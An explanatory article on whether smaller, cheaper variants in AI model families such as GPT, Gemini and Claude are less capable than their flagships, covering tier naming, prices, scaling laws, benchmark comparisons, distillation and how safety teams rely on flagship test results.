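# Are smaller and faster versions of an AI model less capable, and how can one check?

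## What smaller, faster and less capable mean in a model family

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers sell these models in families, whose members share a name but differ in price, speed or size. The flagship is the model that the developer presents as the most capable in the family at a given date. The rest are variants, which cost less or run faster. Developers intend them for high-volume work, such as copying invoices into accounting software or answering customers.

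"Smaller", "faster", "cheaper" and "less capable" are four different descriptions, and a model can fit one without fitting the others. Buyers, researchers and safety teams commonly assume that a variant can do less than its flagship. This assumption is often fine, and it saves work. A company that has watched the flagship fail at a job doesn't try the variant on it, and a safety team that has tested the flagship for dangerous abilities may let the results stand for the whole family.

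### Basic terms

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and its size is how many it has. The model turns its input into lists of numbers and combines them with its parameters, layer after layer, until it produces a probability for every possible next token. A larger model usually does more arithmetic per token, so on the same hardware it tends to be slower and cost more.

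Training compute is the total arithmetic used to set a model's parameters. It grows with the model's size and the amount of text the model is trained on. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on less text or a small one on more.

After a model's initial training on large text collections, post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Post-training can leave two models of the same size with quite different skills.

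A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One example is the laboratory troubleshooting benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards). Biologists with PhDs wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves and added three questions to each about an error and the failed result, making 156 questions. OpenAI compared the models' answers with those of 12 other experts.

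The harness is the software around a model in a test, which sets the prompts, tools, time limits and scoring. For a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI gave its models a Linux computer with security tools installed and software for running commands. Changing the harness can change a model's score, and also which of two models scores higher. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra tie at 57.0 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, after a correction that penalizes long answers. Without the correction, Terra leads 58.7 to 55.6.

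### What a tier name states

OpenAI introduced the names Sol, Terra and Luna in June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the number marks a model's generation, while the names mark "durable capability tiers" that can advance at their own pace. Sol was the flagship, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Terra cost half as much as Sol, and Luna a fifth as much. Box's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra model card* puts Terra at roughly the level of the "mini" models in earlier GPT-5 families.

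In September, less than three months after Sol became the top model, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra above it. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes the new Sol as a mid-priced model for common tasks that need less intelligence. So "Sol" meant the best model on sale in July and the second-best in September. The version numbers no longer match either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* shows a line-up of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

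For most of 2026, Google named its models Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. According to ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini*, a tracker of Google's price page, in late August the company was selling two models called Flash, one at three times the price of the other. The more expensive one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cost three quarters as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has since introduced new names with Gemini 4. According to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026), Carbon is the flagship, Hydrogen handles quick everyday requests, and Neon, released on November 18, sits between them.

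Anthropic names its models Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* lists Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in the Claude 5.5 family of autumn 2026. Fable was at version 5.1 in September.

The table gives launch prices for some of these models, in dollars per million tokens. The prices of Carbon and Hydrogen are a little less trustworthy than the rest because they come from a software directory, TrustList (*Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers at $2 and $10* and *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*).

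| Developer | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2, then 4 from December | 10, then 20 from December |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 |
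| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A tier name, then, gives a price and a position in a range, and both can move. It gives no size.

### Size, speed, price and release date

Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and seldom publish how many there are. The data and training section of the July card for GPT-5.6 gives neither a parameter count nor a figure for training compute. OpenAI does refer to "the smaller Terra and Luna models", so an outsider can know that Luna is smaller than Sol, but not by how much.

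Speed depends on hardware and settings as well as on size. OpenAI announced in June that it would serve Sol, the largest of the three, on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second. Even on ordinary hardware, a cheaper model isn't always faster. Vercel resells access to many models, and its page *GPT 5.6 Terra* lists 87 tokens a second for an OpenAI model at Luna's price and 99 for one at Sol's. The cheaper model started answering sooner, after 1.5 seconds rather than 2.5. These figures come from one reseller in July, and the order might be reversed in another week.

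Speed can also mean the time a whole task takes, which depends on how many tokens the model writes. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked Anthropic's small, fast model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The drawing took 7 seconds at the lowest level. At the highest, it took 5 minutes and 9 seconds and cost about 36 times as much.

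Price is the property that buyers see, but it is the least reliable guide to size, speed and capability. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 for input in June and was charging a promotional $0.20 by September, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). That drop of four fifths doesn't mean the model shrank by as much. In November, an introductory price made Google's flagship, Carbon, cheaper per token than Neon, the variant below it, for about twelve days until the offer expired at the end of the month.

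The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it takes, not just the price per token. Google says a task on Neon, at its default setting, costs 32 percent less than the same task on Carbon. Neon's price per token is 25 percent below Carbon's full price and 50 percent above Carbon's introductory price. Whichever price Google used, Neon must be finishing the task with fewer tokens, unless discounts for reused input explain the difference. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reports another of Google's figures, 60 percent cheaper, presumably from a different set of tasks. Haiku 5.5's list price for prompts of ordinary length is 90 percent below Haiku 4.5's, but Anthropic puts the saving in use at around 75 percent. One reason may be that the new model splits text into smaller pieces. Willison counted about 1.25 times as many tokens for the same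 long prompt.

Release date is easy to forget because tier names don't show it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model, used at its higher effort settings, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, at about a hundredth of the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol had been the flagship less than three months before. It was reasonable to believe that Luna was less capable than Sol within either generation, but this did not hold across the two generations on at least this test.

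### One name, two models

Even a full name with a version number may not identify a single model. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex, the company's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. For a while, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at the same time. OpenAI distinguishes them by month of release in its August card.

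The July and August releases of GPT-5.6 Sol scored differently on two biology tests, so a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is ambiguous without the month. One test asks the model to pick, from five similar protein designs, the one that binds to its target. Given four attempts, the July release succeeded in 7.6 percent of cases and the August release in 5.27 percent. On a test of DNA design, the figures were 13.7 and 12.55 percent. Both releases fell far short of the levels that OpenAI treats as a warning sign (30 and 90 percent), and gaps this small may be noise.

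OpenAI did not test the August models for AI self-improvement, on the grounds that the August Sol had shown similar capabilities to the July Sol on several other evaluations. The July release thus served as a reference model, a tested model whose results someone applies to another. The two Sol models shared a name and a tier, and OpenAI had some direct comparisons between them, so this inference had more support than one from a flagship to a variant would.

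### Three claims inside one assumption

"The variant is less capable" can mean at least three things.

- **The average claim:** the variant scores lower overall.
- **The every-task claim:** the variant scores no higher than the flagship on any kind of task.
- **The threshold claim:** the variant cannot reach a capability threshold that the flagship did not reach. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

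People slide from one to another without noticing. Some invented scores, in percent of tasks solved, show why they shouldn't:

| Kind of task | Flagship | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 68 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 66 |
| Long documents | 70 | 62 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 52 | 60 |
| Average | 69 | 64 |

The average claim holds here, because the variant scores five points lower than the flagship on average. The every-task claim is false, because the variant scores eight points higher on laboratory troubleshooting. The threshold claim depends on where the threshold is. If the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards at 55 percent on laboratory troubleshooting, the claim fails, because the variant crosses the threshold and the flagship doesn't. If the threshold is 65 percent, neither model reaches it, so the threshold claim holds even though the every-task claim is false.

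Which model has the higher average depends on how the kinds of task are weighted. The table weights all four equally. If laboratory questions made up more than about 54 percent of the total and the other three kinds split the rest equally, the variant would have the higher average with the same answers.

If the every-task claim is true, the variant's average can't be higher than the flagship's, however the tasks are weighted. The threshold claim also follows, provided the threshold is defined by scores on those same tasks. Neither a lower average nor the threshold claim implies the every-task claim. A variant with a lower average can still do better than the flagship on any single kind of task, including the dangerous one.

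Real scores can follow this pattern, though less neatly. In exercises that require a complete attack on a simulated network, the August Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios and the August Luna passed 8 of 13. Luna scored highest, at 82.97 percent, on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. But OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the models, which favors models that refuse more often. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that Sol is better at every task.

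Sometimes a smaller model may not be less capable even on average. Mint reports that Google says Neon matched or exceeded Carbon in overall quality in Google's initial tests, though Google still recommends Carbon for the hardest long-running projects.

Buyers with a mixed workload mostly need to know whether a smaller model is less capable on average, and a wrong guess costs them some money. A buyer with one job needs the score for that job. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra over the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra for the most complex coding, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra beat GPT-6.1 Sol at lower cost on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Researchers who test only the flagship and treat its score as a ceiling for the family assume that smaller models are no better at any task, usually without stating this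 assumption.

Safety teams depend on the threshold claim, as Google did when it relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for a model it had not tested. If the claim is wrong, a developer can sell a model without the safeguards its own policy requires. Whether the claim holds can depend heavily on the choice of reference model. In June OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In October OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1 Terra, priced at a fifth of Sol's rate for input and a sixth for output, did reach that threshold. The threshold claim would have failed with Sol as the reference model, but it held with Astra, the flagship by then, because Astra had already crossed every threshold that Terra crossed.

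## How size and training data set what a model can do

A smaller model is probably less capable than a larger one trained in the same way. When researchers train a series of language models that differ only in size, the larger ones nearly always predict text better. The improvement is regular enough to fit with a short formula, called a scaling law, which also includes the amount of training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can predict better than a large one trained on little, so size alone doesn't show which of two models is more capable.

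### The formula

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.937 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

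Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
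- E = 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text. It isn't zero because most sentences could have continued in more than one way.
- A = 406.4 and the exponent 0.34 set how much loss comes from the model's limited size. Doubling N cuts this term by about 21 percent.
- B = 410.7 and the exponent 0.28 set how much comes from limited training text. Doubling D cuts this term by about 18 percent.

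For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the calculated loss is the sum of three terms. The parameter term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion^0.34 (about 4,868), which is 0.0835. The data term is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion^0.28 (about 2,517), which is 0.1632. Adding the constant term, 1.69, gives a loss of 1.937. The table compares this model with one of 8 billion parameters.

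| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| 8 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.1745 | 0.1632 | 2.028 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.1745 | 0.0840 | 1.949 |
| 8 billion | 30 trillion | 0.1745 | 0.0692 | 1.934 |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.0692 | 1.843 |

When two models are trained on the same amount of data, the larger one always has the lower predicted loss, because the data terms are identical and the size term shrinks as N grows. Training the small model on more data can close the gap. Its predicted loss is slightly above the large model's 1.937 at 15 trillion tokens and slightly below it at 30 trillion.

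More text doesn't reduce the small model's size term, so its loss can never fall below about 1.865. The 70-billion-parameter model gets below that figure after training on about 11 trillion tokens, so the small model can overtake it only if the large model's training stopped before then.

Catching up also takes more computation. Training requires roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the small model's 30-trillion-token run takes about two and a half times as many as training the large model on 1.4 trillion tokens. But once trained, the small model needs only about a ninth as many operations as the large one for each token it reads or writes.

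### How far to trust the example

The small model's lead at 30 trillion tokens is only 0.003, and it depends on rounding. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, tried to reproduce the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 points from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot. The published constants fitted those points badly.

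Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. First, Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants for publication. They rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, a difference that matters at trillions of tokens. Second, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, and exponents of 0.3478 for size and 0.3658 for data.

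Running the same example through all three sets of constants gives different winners:

| Constants | 70 billion on 1.4 trillion | 8 billion on 15 trillion | 8 billion on 30 trillion | Tokens the 8-billion model needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.937 | 1.949 | 1.934 | about 26 trillion |
| Published, unrounded | 1.921 | 1.944 | 1.931 | about 56 trillion |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.974 | 2.022 | 2.015 | no amount is enough |

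The refit is probably more accurate than the published formula. It implies that the best use of a training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, whereas their published formula implies about 70. But the refit's constants are also uncertain (the standard error on B is more than half of B), and they depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and gets an E of about 1.87. With those constants, too, the small model never matches the larger one.

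All of this extrapolates well beyond the experiments. Thirty trillion tokens is 60 times the longest run behind the original formula, and 70 billion parameters is more than four times the largest model. The shape of the formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the effects of size and data interact instead of adding up. On one collection of training runs, its error on models larger than those it was fitted to was about a third of the original formula's, but the two did about equally well on the farthest extrapolations from the same runs.

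The general point holds despite the dispute, because Hoffmann and colleagues also tested it by building a model. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used the same amount of training compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, as all three sets of constants above predict. A smaller model trained on more data can therefore be more capable than a larger one, at least when the larger model was trained on too little data, as most large models were in 2022.

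Developers have since had a reason to train models on more text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people also has to pay for running it. *Chinchilla Scaling*, Epoch AI's web version of the replication, explains that this usually favors a smaller model. A cheap variant may therefore have been trained on far more text per parameter than its flagship, though outsiders usually can't check.

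### From loss to test scores

Loss is only a loose guide to how well a model does the tasks that buyers and safety teams care about. With the rounded constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.057 below Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Loss is an average over every token, and how well a model predicts most tokens in ordinary text is weak evidence of whether it can find a bug or plan an experiment, so two models with the same loss can differ on any particular task.

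The formula also leaves out post-training, which can change scores a lot, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Developers also keep improving their training methods. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard to find how large a model had to be to average 35 percent on six benchmarks. That size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that some of the drop may come from developers tuning their models to the benchmarks, but it is hard to explain a tenfold change by tuning alone. Size is therefore a reasonable guide to capability only among models that one developer trained in the same way at about the same time.

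### What a small model lacks most

Some abilities depend on size more than others, and the clearest case is storing facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew how much information the biographies contained and could measure how much each model retained. The models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and stored about half as much after 100.

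At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, and a 70-billion-parameter model could hold 17.5 gigabytes. A date of birth within a known century takes about 15 bits, so the smaller model would have room for roughly a billion of them and the larger for nine billion. Real training text covers facts much less evenly than invented biographies do, repeating some millions of times and others only once or twice, so a small model is likely to lose obscure facts first. More reasoning effort won't recover a fact that the model never stored, but a search tool can supply it. Testing a small variant without search may therefore understate what it can do for a user who has search.

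Size also seems to help with reasoning, particularly when a problem has many conditions to satisfy at once. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared two pairs of open models on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming:

| Smaller model | Score (%) | Larger model | Score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.35 | Qwen3-32B | 65.78 | 6.43 |
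| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.51 | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.89 | 7.38 |

The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Increasing the size four to six times thus raised the score by 6 or 7 points.

To explain the gap, Lin and Huang ran every question ten times on each model and kept those where the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher. This left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. A third model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the two models' written reasoning and listed what the larger one had done better, and software grouped these descriptions by similarity. The most common theme was the use of constraints. The larger models more often turned a problem's stated and unstated conditions into equations or bounds, which they used to rule out answers and check intermediate steps, while the smaller ones more often tried possibilities one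 by one.

This account is plausible, but the method could hardly have produced one unflattering to the larger model. Lin and Huang selected only questions that the larger model clearly won, which excluded any on which the smaller model reasoned better. They also told Gemini which model had been right and asked why that model had succeeded. The overall gaps of 6 and 7 points don't have this problem, because they include every question.

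### Changing the size and little else

The fairest way to isolate the effect of size is to train models of several sizes the same way. Zhao, Di and colleagues (2026), in *MiniOpt*, did this with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model read an optimization problem in plain language, such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses to several shops, and wrote a program to solve it. All three sizes received the same training, first on worked examples and then in two rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded programs whose answers were correct.

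Zhao and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of problems. The share of correct answers rose with size on every set, averaging 50.33 percent for the smallest model, 59.65 for the middle one and 64.76 for the largest. This is about the strongest evidence there is for the usual assumption that smaller models are less capable, but the gains were very uneven. On the harder half of a benchmark called Mamo, which has 211 problems, the smallest model solved 17, the middle one 100 and the largest 108. On another set of 242 problems, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added only one correct answer.

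The order also changes with the measure. Zhao and colleagues recorded how many of the programs ran without an error, whether or not the answer was right. The table gives results for the smallest set and for OptiBench, which has 605 problems, with the published percentages converted into counts.

| Result | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-problem set: programs that ran | 13 | 11 | 16 |
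| 18-problem set: correct answers | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| OptiBench: programs that ran | 497 | 480 | 450 |
| OptiBench: correct answers | 308 | 334 | 363 |

The reversal on the 18-problem set is a difference of two programs and could easily be chance. The one on OptiBench is harder to dismiss, since the largest model produced 47 fewer programs that ran than the smallest did. But when the largest model's programs did run, they were correct 81 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the smallest model. Checking only whether the code ran would have ranked the three models in exactly the wrong order.

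The same experiments show why the training method has to stay fixed when comparing model sizes. Without reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.24 percent. Reinforcement learning added 32 points, while going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 5.

Few outsiders can train their own series, so they usually test models that a developer has already released in several sizes. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, gave four sizes of Qwen2.5 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions about what a drone should do next. All four were stored at the same reduced precision. The scores rose steeply:

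| Parameters | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.00 |
| 1.5 billion | 38.50 |
| 3 billion | 53.60 |
| 7 billion | 66.15 |

With seven options per question, guessing would get about 14 percent, so the smallest model was no better than chance. Michelson and colleagues warn that the four releases may differ in training as well as size. They also tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model from another family, LFM2, which scored 68.35 percent. Given the statistical uncertainty, it tied with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though it is only a little over a third as large.

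Size had a less regular effect in a test where models had to use tools over several steps. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) used 60 tasks from ITBench, a benchmark of computer operations work. The model had to find the cause of an unexpected cloud bill in 25 tasks and trace a system failure through logs and alerts in the other 35. The models, from the Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, all had the same tools and instructions and at most 12 steps, and attempted each task three times.

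Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size in any of the three families, and mid-sized models sometimes matched or beat larger ones. Qwen's coding models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all averaged 33.9 percent. The smallest of them took 1.45 seconds per task and the largest 6.22, so choosing the largest would have made each task slower without improving average accuracy. The best-scoring Phi model had only 3.8 billion parameters.

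The test was too small to rule out a real advantage of 3 or 4 points for the larger models. It had 60 tasks, so each was worth 1.7 points, and a different choice of tasks could have moved the scores by several points. More than half of the tasks involved tracing failures, and these were so hard that the best models solved only about 6 to 10 percent of them. That left little room for differences between larger and smaller models to show.

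The shared harness may also have affected the results. Wang and Woisetschläger deliberately gave every model the same instructions, which kept the comparison equal but may have hidden what some models could do. Tool errors and running out of steps together accounted for nearly half of the Phi models' failures on the billing tasks, whereas the Qwen models usually failed by finishing with a wrong answer. The results are good evidence that a larger model can fail to score higher in a given setup, but weaker evidence that it couldn't have scored higher in a better one.

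### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In 2022, researchers launched a contest to find such tasks, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and gave awards to eleven. In one winning task, models had to write a famous saying with a different last word, but the larger models tended to write the familiar ending. Lower loss may even cause this error, since a model that has learned its training text better has also learned the clichés better.

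Some of these trends reversed when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google ran the eleven tasks on larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters. Scores still fell with size on only four tasks. On six others, they fell at first and then rose, so medium-sized models did worst. Anyone who had tested only the small and medium models would have wrongly predicted that the large one would do even worse.

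## How a smaller model is trained from a larger one, and when it overtakes it

Developers often train a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher) as well as on ordinary text. This is called distillation, and it usually makes the small model better than ordinary training would for the same money, though the student tends to remain slightly less capable than its teacher. When a small model overtakes a larger one, the cause is usually something other than distillation, such as another round of post-training.

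### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that one small model could learn from a large group of models. Hinton and colleagues stressed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain useful information that the correct label lacks. For example, a model shown a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to call it a garbage truck, but far less likely still to call it a carrot.

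The same is true of text. Suppose a teacher is predicting the next word after "The capital of Australia is". It computes a raw score for each candidate, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is a candidate's logit and T is a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so the unlikely candidates count for more in training. Some invented logits show the effect:

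| Next word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 93.6% | 72.6% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 16.2% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| banana | −2 | 0.03% | 1.3% |

The student then trains to reduce a loss with two parts. Apart from a small extra term that keeps training stable, this is the version in Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), *Distillation Scaling Laws*:

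$$\text{Loss} = (1-\lambda)\,(-\ln q_c) + \lambda\,T^2\left(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \ln q_i^{(T)}\right)$$

- The first part is the ordinary training loss. The student's probability for the token that actually came next, at a temperature of 1, is q with the subscript c.
- The second part compares the teacher's probabilities, p, with the student's, q, both at temperature T. It is smallest when the two match exactly.
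- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the second part counts.
- T² corrects a side effect. Raising the temperature weakens the second part's influence on the student's parameters by roughly T², so without this factor a change of temperature would also change the balance between the two parts.

Two students might both give Canberra 80 percent. The first gives Sydney 12 percent, Melbourne 7 and banana 1, while the second gives Sydney and Melbourne 1 percent each and banana 18. Both have an ordinary loss of 0.22. At a temperature of 1, the comparison with the teacher comes to 0.35 for the first student and 0.50 for the second, so distillation corrects an error that ordinary training on this sentence would miss.

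Hinton and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, after they raised a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had apparently learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits. Recognizing digits is very different from what a modern language model does, but the result is a reason not to assume that a smaller model trained this way knows nothing about a topic its developer left out of the training examples.

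Language models seem to need less adjustment. Busbridge and colleagues trained their best students at a temperature of 1, probably because a language model's predictions are already spread over many plausible words. They also found that dropping the first part of the loss made no clear difference.

### Correcting the student's own text

The developer also has to choose whose text the student learns from. The simplest choice is to have the teacher generate worked answers to thousands of questions and train the student to predict them token by token. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can do it with text bought from a competitor.

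The student model is trained only to continue good text. But in use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and its training contained few examples of how to recover from them.

In on-policy distillation, the smaller model (the student) writes the answer. The larger model (the teacher) computes its own probabilities at every token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The student is therefore corrected where it goes wrong. A developer can easily do this with its own flagship, but an outsider who can only buy the flagship's text usually can't.

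Developers commonly use both methods, starting by training the student on the teacher's text. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a typical recipe for training a 4-billion-parameter model from a 30-billion-parameter one. The student first learned from 20,000 solutions written by the teacher. It then answered 50,000 other questions four times each and learned from the teacher's corrections.

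The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two stages for six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and measures how much the second stage helps. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first stage and trained it further on mathematics and programming, once with reinforcement learning and once with on-policy distillation. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with 30 questions a year. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

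| Test | Teacher's text only | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Extra computing, in GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher scores with a tenth of the computing. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude the time spent training the teacher model, but a developer that sells the teacher has to train it anyway.

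The Qwen team also counted the AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning didn't change the number. Distillation raised it from 27 to 28 on the 2024 exam and from 25 to 26 on the 2025 exam. The team concludes that a stronger teacher expands what the student can solve, whereas reinforcement learning only made it solve the same problems more often. That may well be right, but one extra problem per exam is weak evidence.

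### How close the student gets

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss. They found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, so a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer are equally good teachers if they predict text equally well.

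A stronger teacher model can produce a worse student. As the teachers improved, they became harder for the students to match, and beyond a certain point the resulting students were worse. A developer's best flagship model may therefore be a poor teacher for its smallest variant.

Distillation also doesn't remove the limit that size places on a model. It gets a small model to a given loss with less text and computing, but only up to a point that depends on the small model's size. With enough text, ordinary training does at least as well. Busbridge and colleagues advise against distillation if a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student. A developer already selling a flagship model has a teacher, so distillation is often the cheaper way to make a variant. These findings are about how well models predict web pages, and distillation in post-training might behave differently.

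The Qwen3 models show how small the remaining gap can be. One student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 3 billion of 30 billion. Its teacher was either Qwen3-32B, which uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, or the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, but the Qwen team doesn't specify which. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B beat the student on 19 of 23 tests, mostly by 3 points or less, and lost slightly on the other four.

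The flagship also beat the student on most tests, but the student did better on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, scoring 89.5 percent to the flagship's 80.3. A variant in this family can therefore outperform its flagship on at least one task. Qwen3-32B, the better of the two possible teachers on this test, scored 88.8, so the student may have learned the skill from it. The student hardly exceeded Qwen3-32B on any test.

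### How a student can pass its teacher

The part of the loss that compares the student with the teacher is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Busbridge and colleagues found that some students reached a lower loss than their teachers, but their experiments included students larger than the teacher. To overtake its teacher, a smaller student needs an advantage that comes from something other than imitation or size.

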